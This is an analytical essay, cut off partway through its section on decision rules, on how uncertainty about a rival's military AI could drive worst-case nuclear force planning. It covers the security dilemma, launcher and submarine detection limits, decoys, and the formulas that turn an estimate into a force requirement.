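# The security dilemma and worst-case planning over artificial intelligence in nuclear forces

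## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, so that both may end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and scholars of international relations have since used it to explain how governments that did not want a war could still arm against each other. More recently, some analysts have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) in strategic forces, meaning a state's long-range nuclear weapons and the warning, command and communication systems that serve them. They fear that a state worried about its nuclear deterrent will assume the worst about a rival's AI, even if the AI does not work very well, and respond with a larger arsenal, wider dispersal or a faster launch posture. Some also argue that these fears will be harder to calm than those about missiles and bombers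 because machine-learning systems are so opaque.

### The security dilemma

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) began with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears that another will attack it, and so gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure, "prepare for the worst" and gather power of their own, which alarms the first group. The security dilemma therefore included worst-case planning from the start, meaning planning forces around the most dangerous capability a rival might have instead of the one it most probably has.

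The British historian Herbert Butterfield described nearly the same predicament in 1951 but attributed it to how leaders think. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain his "irreducible dilemma" as a failure to enter into the other side's fear, because leaders know that they mean no harm and cannot see why anyone would doubt it. Butterfield thought that statesmen could not escape this. But according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Herz believed that two adversaries could come to see each other's hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. If Butterfield was right, reassurance (convincing a rival that no attack will come unless it attacks first) was close to hopeless long before anyone put AI in a nuclear force.

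Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the usual short definition: many of the things a state does to increase its security reduce the security of others. In his example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size inevitably menaced any state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis also argued that the dilemma varies in severity, and he distinguished four cases by whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether the weapons for each look different. His remarks on vulnerability bear most directly on nuclear weapons. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive a surprise attack or a broken promise, but it has to react to the first ambiguous sign if one blow could destroy it.

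A spiral here means a series of reactions between states that mainly want security, not a conflict with a rival that really does want to attack. The two situations are hard to tell apart. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warned that behaviour alone rarely settles the question, since greed and fear can produce the same hostile acts. Booth and Wheeler accordingly divide the problem into deciding what the rival's weapons are for and then deciding how to respond. They also quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". The argument about AI is largely a prediction that governments will follow this advice.

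### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals have it, and each recognises that the other does, neither can start a nuclear war without exposing itself to destruction. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says it was arguably part of the reason for the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century.

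Jervis explained why second-strike capability should ease the security dilemma. Both sides can have it at once, unlike naval superiority. A state can offset whatever a rival spends on trying to disarm it by spending much less on protecting its own weapons, and neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than one percent of national product, and most of that money went on spare systems as insurance against the worst conceivable case. American planners were therefore already planning for the worst in 1978, at a cost the country could afford.

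The argument depends on survivability, the share of a nuclear force that would remain usable after an attack. The danger to survivability is counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that if a counterforce first strike succeeded, a great-power war could begin and end within hours, leaving the defender at the attacker's mercy.

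According to Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), the United States, Russia and China put nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers because more accurate weapons had made fixed missile silos easier targets. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Horowitz and his co-authors observe that such forces are safe today largely because an attacker cannot find and track them long enough to hit them. Jervis had identified hidden submarines as the hardest problem for any state that wanted to escape retaliation. He also noted that a state with no intention of attacking may still research how to hunt submarines, because it needs to know whether its own are safe. The same could easily be true of software for finding mobile launchers.

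### Machine learning and its three uses

Older AI systems follow rules that people write by hand, such as what to do when a sensor gives a certain reading. A machine-learning system gets examples instead, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers fit them. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that deep learning has dominated the field for at least a decade because more data and computing power have kept improving performance. Its drawback is opacity, the difficulty that outsiders and often the owner have in knowing what an AI system can or will do. Because nobody wrote the rules that such a system follows, people cannot simply look them up. Horowitz and colleagues add that an enemy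 can fool a neural network with doctored inputs or corrupt the data from which it learns. In 2019 they judged these tools too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

Three uses are at issue.

- Warning: software reads satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. False alarms do happen. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported an American strike that did not exist.
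- Targeting: software sifts images and signals to find the other side's launchers and submarines.
- Command: software advises leaders or helps to carry their orders. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of commanders under pressure who receive menus of options from an algorithm, and who trust the machine over their own judgment.

The security dilemma is sharpest in targeting, because a system that finds launchers directly lowers their chance of surviving an attack. AI in warning or command alarms a rival less directly, because it might cause mistakes or speed up decisions.

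These ambitions predate modern AI. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use hand-written rules to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to strike Soviet mobile launchers. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would fire its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders seem to have chosen a version that passed launch authority to officers in the field and kept a human in the loop.

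### The argument as a chain

The argument starts with two hypothetical nuclear-armed states, A and B, where B keeps most of its deterrent on mobile launchers.

1. A adopts AI. It sets machine-learning software to work on its satellite images, perhaps with some other enemy in mind.
2. B cannot see what the software can do. B's analysts can count A's satellites, but a count tells them little about how often the software recognises a launcher under trees.
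3. B's planners assume the worst. They plan as if A could find most of the launchers on a bad day.
4. B changes its forces. It builds more missiles, scatters them more widely, or moves towards launch on warning, a posture of firing when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land.
5. A takes the change as a threat. More missiles on a shorter fuse look, from A's side, like preparation for a first strike, and A now has its own worst case to plan for.
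6. A tries to reassure B and fails, because the system is opaque. Even if A let B's experts examine the software, they might not learn how it would perform against B's launchers, or how much better the next version would be.

Two of these links are claims about technology, namely that outsiders cannot measure a rival's AI and that this opacity defeats attempts to reassure them. The other four are claims about how governments behave. The chain can hold even if A's software doesn't work, but B's planners must find the threat believable, which is a weaker requirement that may still not be met.

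Each link also affects the process differently. If B changes its forces and A does not respond, there is no spiral, although B may have wasted money or adopted a more dangerous launch posture. If A can reassure B, the process may start and then stop.

Some of the links already have a little support. On adoption, the Irregular Warfare Center describes three competing powers that are all quickly building AI into their nuclear systems. On visibility, Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that current assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They are writing about AI in general, though, and a system for finding launchers may leave more clues, such as the sensors it needs.

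The best early example of the behavioural links is Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone with an enormous warhead. Russian television showed a briefing slide of it in November 2015. Geist and Lohn read it as a reaction to American counterforce and missile defence, and probably as a last-ditch means of retaliation, but Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon. This looks very like B changing its forces and A becoming alarmed. However, Russia feared American capabilities in general, and the AI was in its own drone, so the case supports the claims about behaviour much more than any claim specific to AI.

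### The RAND workshops

RAND, an American research organisation, was the first to set out the AI version at length. It held three workshops in May and June 2017, and Geist and Lohn wrote up the results in 2018. In 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors still called the subject understudied and listed the RAND paper among the few exceptions.

The first workshop met in Santa Monica with 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They worked through four imagined futures and asked where the states involved might be interested in AI. In one, Russia gains a significant lead in strategic weapons, and in another, China reaches parity with both Russia and the United States.

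The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants and a stronger contingent of AI researchers. They split on whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in neural networks that generate realistic fakes, thought states would always be able to fool such a system.

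The third brought 15 people to Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. When asked how they would thwart a rival's tracking system, the participants suggested targeting its sensors and communications instead of the AI.

Geist and Lohn concluded from this that a tracking and targeting system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and the whole argument depends on that claim. They thought a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, and supported this with a calculation of how many warheads it takes to destroy a moving launcher. They also had a precedent in missile defence, where pursuing a technology that was not viable still unsettled the arms competition. Lohn and Geist (2018) stressed in a companion commentary, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, that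 AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

The experts disagreed about all of this, and the paper sorts them into three camps. Complacents thought the destabilising tasks were too hard for AI, because there would never be enough data and software would still not reliably tell launchers from decoys by 2040. Alarmists thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance, and many wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions altogether. They also argued that a state that believes it is losing its second-strike capability will feel pressure to strike first or expand its arsenal, whether or not the belief is true. Subversionists cared most about how easily an enemy can trick a learning system, which could be stabilising or destabilising. A state that trusts its ability to fool its rival's trackers may stop worrying about its launchers,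 but one that thinks it can fool the rival's warning system may start to find a first strike attractive.

The paper is a forecast for 2040, drawn from discussions among at most 50 people. Nobody at the workshops measured how a planner or a government responds to a rival's AI, so the paper is not evidence that the chain operates. Geist and Lohn suspected that the Complacent view was underrepresented, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues.

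One part of the forecast is out of date, though. Complacents thought an "AI winter", a long stall in the field, was likely, but Rendall and his co-authors describe steady gains. The Complacents' other argument, about scarce data and good decoys, does not depend on a stall and remains unresolved.

Later writers have mostly kept the argument's basic structure. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, took the discussion to workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons to edge towards hair-trigger alert and to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said that AI could spur arms races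 and riskier postures even if it never undermined deterrence.

The political scientist James Fearon raises the main technical doubt. Rendall and his co-authors report that he expects countermeasures to defeat the search for submarines and launchers, even if the searcher is far more intelligent than any human. Geist has since moved partway toward this view. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he now argues that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that seeks, and so allow deterrence to hold. A state would be reassured by this only if it believed that its decoys fooled its rival's software, and it may have no way of testing them against that software.

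## Estimating what a rival's AI could do to a nuclear force

Suppose an analyst in state B has to estimate how many of B's mobile launchers state A could find and destroy. She will probably never see A's software. But she can see much of the equipment around it, and some of the hardest limits on an attack come from distance, speed and seawater, which A's programmers cannot change.

### What the analyst can see

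Satellites are the easiest part of a rival's capability to count. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that about 100 satellites a year went into orbit between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. A French SPOT satellite of the 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of ten metres. The American company Planet now flies 21 SkySats, which each weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million and have a resolution of half a metre. They can photograph a given place about six times a day, and Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30. China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as it began to use them for military surveillance and targeting. Fetter and Sankaran say that the main motive for such constellations is routine military work, but that the constellations could still make a rival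 worry about its nuclear forces.

Analysts can learn a drone's size when it appears at a parade or trade show, but they have to guess most of the rest. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, his testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Horowitz (2026) uses the length of one underwater drone from Beijing's September 2025 parade to estimate that it can travel at least 1,000 nautical miles. In 2024, a Chinese company exhibited another underwater drone that can launch torpedoes, but it has had so little coverage since that its status is unclear.

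The same testimony describes China's "Transparent Ocean" programme, a plan to link sensors from the seabed to space. It has five layers: seabed listening posts joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that combines their data. The published work comes from Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Horowitz infers that the system is still in the research and prototype stage. That seems reasonable, although a secret military version would not appear in journals.

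Governments also publish their priorities. The State of Connecticut's *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority* reports that the American strategy for security technology puts undersea dominance first among three target areas, and mentions both the survival of American submarines and the hunt for other countries' submarines. A reader in Beijing can tell from this that the United States will spend money on undersea technology, but not which of the two purposes it will fund.

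Large computing sites are hard to hide because of their size and power supply, but observers can learn little from them about how well a rival's AI performs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, points out that a model can do many tasks with enough computing power that it cannot do when it reasons briefly. A's system might therefore look mediocre in peacetime and do much better in a crisis, when A gives it every available chip. The paper discusses general-purpose models, though, and a narrow program that recognises launchers in photographs may gain much less from extra computing.

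Exercises show whether A practises passing a sighting quickly from a satellite to a bomber crew, but they can't show the whole attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy noted that no state can rehearse a disarming strike against every enemy submarine, or test its malware on the enemy's real command network without appearing to start a war.

### What stays hidden

The first thing the analyst doesn't know is what training data A has. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has a large stock of launcher images, since China parades these vehicles through its capital. Their weight and speed are also publicly available. But a clean launcher on parade looks very different from a muddy one under netting in winter, and the analyst doesn't know how many images A has of launchers hidden in those conditions.

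She also doesn't know how often A's software overlooks a launcher or mistakes a timber lorry for one. A may have measured both error rates on its own test images, but it would not know how well they hold up in a war, when B's crews would be hiding in earnest.

The estimate also depends on how well the parts work together. A satellite, a recognition program and a missile may belong to three organisations, and sharing data between them could take two minutes or two hours.

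Small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the overall result. To catch a launcher, A has to photograph it, recognise it and get the report to a weapon in time. If each step succeeds half the time, A catches about one launcher in eight. If each succeeds nine times in ten, A catches nearly three in four. Out of 100 launchers, about 87 would survive in the first case and 27 in the second, and the analyst cannot tell which estimate is closer from what can be counted from outside.

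The averages also don't reflect that the software's mistakes are not independent, since all 100 launchers face the same software. An effective way of using netting might save almost the entire force, or a software update might expose it. The range of possible outcomes is therefore wider at both ends than the calculation suggests.

### The moving launcher

The speed of an attack is easier to work out. Say that A has seen a launcher once and then lost it. If the launcher drives at speed v for a time t, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. A weapon that destroys launchers within a radius r covers a smaller circle, and dividing the first area by the second gives the minimum number of weapons that A needs:

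N ≥ (vt / r)²

At 30 km/h the launcher can travel 5 km in ten minutes. With a kill radius of 3 km the formula gives 2.8, so A needs at least three weapons. After twenty minutes the launcher could be 10 km away, which quadruples the area, and A needs at least 12. These are minimums, because round blast areas leave gaps unless they overlap. Covering the whole area in the ten-minute case would take six weapons.

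Geist and Lohn used a more detailed RAND model that also allows for limits in sensing and image processing. They report that, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. The W88 figure matches the simple formula partly because of the choice of 30 km/h and 3 km, so the match is not independent confirmation.

The time t runs from the last sighting to the explosion. Some of it passes while the image reaches the ground, someone recognises the launcher, and a commander hears about it and assigns a weapon. AI can shorten much of this, especially the recognition, but it can't make a ballistic missile fly faster. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that the launchers keep moving while the attacker communicates their location and launches its weapons.

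The table below keeps the same speed and kill radius. The times before launch are illustrative.

| A's system | Time before launch | Flight time | How far the launcher could go | Minimum weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People search the images | 20 min | 10 min | 15 km | 25 |
| Software searches, people approve | 2 min | 10 min | 6 km | 4 |
| Perfect, instant software | 0 min | 10 min | 5 km | 3 |
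| Perfect software, weapons based nearby | 0 min | 3 min | 1.5 km | 1 |

Against 100 launchers, the first system needs 2,500 weapons, well above the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy. The second needs 400 and the third 300. Nearly all of the reduction comes from making the software fairly quick rather than from perfecting it.

Even if B's analyst assumes that A's software is perfect, she can conclude that A needs three weapons per launcher, as long as A's missiles are ten minutes away. Flight time sets a minimum number of weapons that she can calculate without knowing how the software works, so the software's opacity matters less here than it first seems to.

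An attacker could get below that floor in two ways. The first is to move its weapons closer. In the RAND model, accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby needed only one or two warheads per launcher, and with flight times of a few minutes even conventional munitions became viable. B would probably notice such a deployment. The second is to use a weapon that receives new information in flight or finds the target on its own at the end of its flight, so that the target has only the time since the last update to move away. Geist and Lohn say that this would take extremely sophisticated guidance. AI might provide that guidance, and B might not find out that it had.

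The table also assumes that A has only just seen the launcher. With six satellite visits a day, the average gap between visits is four hours. The launcher could travel 120 km in that time, and A would need 1,600 weapons. At 30 visits a day, the gap shrinks to 48 minutes and the number of weapons to 64. Software can't shorten the gap because there are no new images to analyze between visits. A needs more satellites or drones, and B can count at least the satellites. A military power would add images from its own satellites to whatever it can buy from a company like Planet.

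Real launchers don't move freely within a circle, because they need roads and their crews have habits. This helps A. American plans in the Cold War used what intelligence agencies had learned about how Soviet launchers moved, and machine learning is good at finding such patterns. But B can respond by simply driving its launchers faster, which Winter-Levy lists among the low-tech countermeasures open to a weaker state. If a launcher drives at 60 km/h instead of 30, A again needs 12 weapons to attack it after ten minutes.

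None of this helps B if A attacks while B's launchers are still in garrison. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime. A surprise attack on a parked launcher needs no tracking. The calculation applies to a crisis in which B has already sent its launchers out. An analyst who starts from the peacetime position should worry less about A's AI than about how much warning B would get.

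### Submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for them mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. A submarine can usually hear that pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can only partly solve the problem of finding submarines. A program that listens for submarines can miss a real one or report one that isn't there, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In a search over a large area, the program must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether it has heard a submarine. If it made a million of these decisions an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in every 10,000, it would report 100 false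 submarines an hour. If AI cut that error rate to a tenth, there would still be 240 false reports a day, and a ship or aircraft might have to check each one. The navy could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the real submarines, which are few and very quiet.

A moving submarine can also enter water that the searcher has just checked. A perfect sensor finds a stationary target in one full sweep of the area. For a random search, the usual formula gives a detection probability of 1 − e^(−k), where k is the area swept divided by the total area. Sweeping an area equal to the total finds the submarine 63 percent of the time, and sweeping three times as much finds it 95 percent of the time, but the probability never reaches 100 percent. An attacker also has to keep track of that submarine, and all the others, until the moment of the attack.

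Most of the latest technical assessments conclude that the submarines will stay hidden. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI on passive sonar signals improves detection, that the gains are incremental, and that a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than in distant seas, where they would hunt another country's. Changes in the ocean may also be making submarines harder to detect, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

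Other specialists disagree. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, argues that networks of drones and new sensors will leave submarines with fewer places to hide, because radar satellites can detect subtle surface ripples and better magnetometers can sense the hull. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Stefanick accepts that some surface effects are visible under certain conditions, but he knows of no evidence that such sensors can reliably search the open ocean for a submarine moving slowly at depth, which is how missile submarines patrol.

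The answer also depends on whose submarines they are. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, while Chinese and Russian ones stay in protected waters near home, partly because American attack submarines could detect them if they left. Winter-Levy recalls that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps on their way to the Atlantic. Soviet submarines were therefore vulnerable for a time without any help from machine learning, though never enough to allow a disarming strike. In a statement to the same commission that heard Horowitz, Erickson (2026) describes China's own ability to hunt submarines as uneven but improving. China is developing a layered detection network inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to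 the Philippines, but its ability is much more limited beyond it.

Published claims can greatly widen the range of estimates. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with state approval, have credited a new AI system with cutting the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, responded that this would take several connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. An American planner can be fairly sure that the true figure is far above 5 percent, but would find it harder to say what the figure is.

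Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario that would upset all of these forecasts. By 2030, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold, so the decade to 2040 brings a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science is fifty years beyond what anyone expected by the end of that submarine's life. If this happened, Stefanick's 20-year outlook would hold for about two years.

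They offer the scenario as motivation and don't claim it is likely. It also leaves out research on hiding, which AI could speed up just as much. While AI might produce a century's worth of sensor designs in ten years, somebody would still have to build the sensors, lay the cables and defend them in contested waters. In his testimony, Horowitz calls AI-enabled transparency of the oceans unlikely because communication underwater is so difficult, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough. The scenario is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast for 2040, but a weaker reason to expect transparent oceans.

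### Why a system that nearly works may be more dangerous

Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective tracker might be more dangerous than one that works. This is more plausible as a claim about the risk of nuclear war than about how frightened B would be, since a tracker that works would leave B disarmed.

In the earlier example, B has 100 launchers, here with one warhead on each. If A can find only five, B loses little by waiting. If A can find all of them and both sides know it, B has no deterrent left, and A may get its way in a crisis without firing anything. Between these extremes, both sides can have a reason to strike first. If A can find 90, B would have ten warheads left after an attack but 100 if it fired first, and A would suffer less by attacking than by being attacked.

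Uncertainty makes this middle ground larger, because B can't tell whether A would find 60 launchers or 99. A may not know either, and an optimistic general might tell the president that it's 99. Geist and Lohn estimate that the windows in which a strike could succeed would last only minutes, which puts pressure on the attacker to act when one appears. The participants in their workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, before anyone has learned its limits. The launcher table gives this claim some support, since software that was merely quick achieved nearly as much as perfect software.

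Even so, ten surviving warheads could destroy ten cities, and few leaders would accept that for the sake of a disarming strike. Missile defence could make such a strike seem less risky. Pimpale notes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. With four interceptors assigned to each of ten incoming warheads, the chance of stopping all ten would be about two in three, if the warheads carried no decoys and the interceptors failed independently. Both assumptions favour the defence, and Pimpale calls current defences grossly inadequate for this purpose. But B's planners may fear that somebody in A's government has made the same calculation and been encouraged by the result.

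It would still be strange for planners to fear a half-working system more than a working one. Geist and Lohn's weaker claim, that a system only has to seem capable, is better supported. When China claimed to have an AI system that finds submarines, Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* said that nuclear powers would probably face pressure to spend money on countermeasures if the system performed as described. This is a trade publication's assessment, not a government decision, but it shows how easily an unproven claim can become an argument for new spending.

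### Physical limits

Several analysts reply that a disarming strike will remain infeasible however good the software becomes. On land, Horowitz writes, A would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, relay their locations and hit them before they moved, while B did everything it could to interfere. At sea, underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and they communicate poorly. A navy would need more sensors than current batteries and electronics allow even to watch British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints.

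Finding everything at once is extremely difficult. If A wants a 90 percent chance of locating all 100 launchers, and its errors are independent, it must find each one with a probability of about 99.9 percent. Submarines leave even less room for error, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, and Winter-Levy argues that a single survivor would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, since nobody can test such a claim beforehand.

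These arguments give strong reasons to doubt that A could win, and a sensible government that accepts them won't attack. They may not reassure B, though, because B has to trust that A accepts them too. But B's planners can use public physics to work out flight times and battery limits for themselves, and they know better than anyone how hard their own launchers are to follow. A worst-case estimate that ignores these facts would be careless, whatever A's software can do.

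Horowitz says the case against AI-enabled counterforce also depends on how quickly algorithms, batteries, communications and the weapons themselves improve. If they all advance faster than most experts expect, the risk grows.

### Decoys and misleading inputs

B can also try to fool the software directly. Such deception bears on Geist's later view, in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), that AI may favour the hider. Some of the methods are old. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and vehicles built to look and behave like launchers, which give the attacker more to track and make it less sure of every sighting. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

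Decoys work because of the same trade-off between false alarms and missed targets that limits sonar. If B adds 100 decoys that A's software can't tell from launchers, A needs 600 weapons instead of 300, at three per target. If A makes the software strict enough to reject most decoys, it will also reject some real launchers, which will then survive.

B can also use doctored inputs and corrupted training data against machine learning. Geist and Lohn describe how researchers altered photographs too slightly for a human to notice and caused an image-recognition program to put them in any category the researchers chose. B's crews could corrupt the training data by driving for years in peacetime in patterns they would never use in a war, so that A's software would learn the wrong habits.

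The RAND paper adds that the attacker doesn't need access to the trained system to manipulate its inputs. This partly answers the worry that B can't test its tricks on A's software, since B could develop them on a similar program of its own. But disguising a heavy truck from a satellite whose camera and position you don't control is much harder than changing a few pixels in a digital photograph. Paint that confuses a camera may also have no effect on radar. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that concealment now has to defeat radar and optical cameras at the same time, and that combining the two threatens the survivability of mobile missiles.

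So deception probably makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed, and it should make A less confident about attempting one. But it may not end the competition between the two sides, because A will train its software on the decoys and B will build better ones. Lalwani expects that this cycle of measures and countermeasures could itself increase instability.

### The user's trust and the rival's fear

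Beliefs about a technology change as people get used to it. Horowitz divides the process into three stages, according to how effective people think the technology is and how effective it really is.

In the automation bias stage, users trust AI too much. Horowitz's examples include the American Patriot missile batteries that shot at friendly aircraft in 2003, when their crews were too confident that the system could tell friend from foe. He considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability because a military that overrates its AI surveillance might take chances in a crisis.

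The technology then improves, but users have become wary of it, which creates a trust gap. Union generals in the American Civil War kept their familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders were already mature. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when a drone had the same capabilities.

In the calibrated stage, experience brings expectations into line with performance. Horowitz presents the model as notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. He also says there isn't yet enough evidence to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability.

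The model describes the people who use a system, but B's analyst is estimating A's system from outside, and her fear may not follow the same path. While A is overconfident, its boasts may frighten B, or B may dismiss them as advertising. During the trust gap, A's officers might leave a working tracker switched off while B sees the satellites overhead and assumes that A relies on the tracker. A then becomes calibrated through tests and experience that B never sees, so B's beliefs may not change.

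B can reduce this uncertainty by training similar software and testing it on its own launchers. It will then learn what a competent rival could achieve and which of its hiding places are worst. The test would not show what A's particular system can do, but B's estimate would rest on data instead of on military parades and press releases. B would also have a working program for hunting launchers, which would look as ambiguous to A as the submarine research that Jervis described.

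## Turning an uncertain estimate into a force requirement

The analyst's estimate is a wide range, but B's government has to order a specific number of launchers. The same estimate can justify 29 launchers or 200, depending on how B's planners treat the unlikely end of that range.

### The formula

Let R be the number of launchers that must survive an attack, and q the share that A would destroy. If B owns N launchers, N × (1 − q) of them survive, so to have R left it needs

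N = R / (1 − q)

If A could destroy half the force, B needs twice as many launchers as it wants to keep. The requirement rises faster as q increases. Raising q from 10 to 20 percent adds only an eighth to it, but going from 80 to 90 percent doubles it, and going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it again. Two optimistic analysts can therefore disagree about A's software without much effect on the budget, but if two pessimists differ by five points, one may want a force twice as large as the other does.

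Planners also choose R, usually cautiously. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US defense secretary, McNamara (1967) said that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would kill over a third of its people and destroy half its industry. American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, so they could have lost four-fifths and still had 400 left.

In this example with invented numbers, B wants 20 launchers to survive. Its analyst thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A's AI would let A destroy 30 percent of B's launchers, and a 10 percent chance that it would let A destroy 90 percent. The average loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 percent.

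| B plans on | q | Launchers needed | Left if A destroys 30% | Left if A destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier case | 30% | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| The average | 36% | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| The worst case | 90% | 200 | 140 | 20 |

Planning on the average adds only three launchers to what B needs in the likelier case, and leaves B about as exposed if A's software turns out to be good. Planning on the worst case would leave B with 20 surviving launchers even then, but B would have to buy nearly seven times as many as in the likelier case. There is a nine in ten chance that 140 would survive when B wanted only 20.

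The figure of 200 depends heavily on R. If B's leaders thought that three surviving launchers would deter A, a force of 30 would be enough even in the worst case.

It also depends on treating A's success as a share of the force. That makes sense for software, which might recognise nine launchers in ten however many there are, but A has a limited number of missiles. Say A has 300 and needs three for each launcher, as in the earlier calculation for perfect software. It can then destroy at most 100 launchers, so B needs 120 instead of 200. B can count A's missiles much more easily than it can judge A's software, and a planner who ignores the missile count will ask for 80 launchers too many.

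### Why the bad case does not average out

Many familiar risks average out over a large number of cases. An insurer with 10,000 houses spread across a country knows roughly how many will burn down next year, because the fires are mostly independent. If each of B's launchers independently had a 36 percent chance of being destroyed, B could buy 39 and be more than 95 percent sure that at least 20 would survive.

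But launchers that all face the same software share the same risk, because an algorithm that finds one can find the rest. If things go badly for B, only four of its 39 launchers survive. B needs so many because buying more launchers of the same type doesn't make this outcome less likely, but only increases the number that survive it.

The real risk would lie somewhere between the two, since a few launchers might be in tunnels or under thick cloud at the time. Even so, a planner who takes the average and adds a small margin has treated the loss of each launcher as independent, when many could be lost at once.

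### Three decision rules

To choose between 29 and 200 launchers, B's planners have to decide how much worse it is to have too few than too many. The larger force requires 171 more launchers. Let L be the harm, measured in launchers, that B suffers if it has bought only 29 and A turns out to be able to destroy 90 percent of them.

A planner who uses expected value multiplies each cost by its probability and chooses the option with the lowest total. The smaller force carries a 10 percent chance of losing L, so the larger one is worth buying if 0.1 × L is more than 171.

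Under minimax, the planner ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of buying 200 launchers is their cost, while the worst outcome of buying 29 is their cost plus the loss L.

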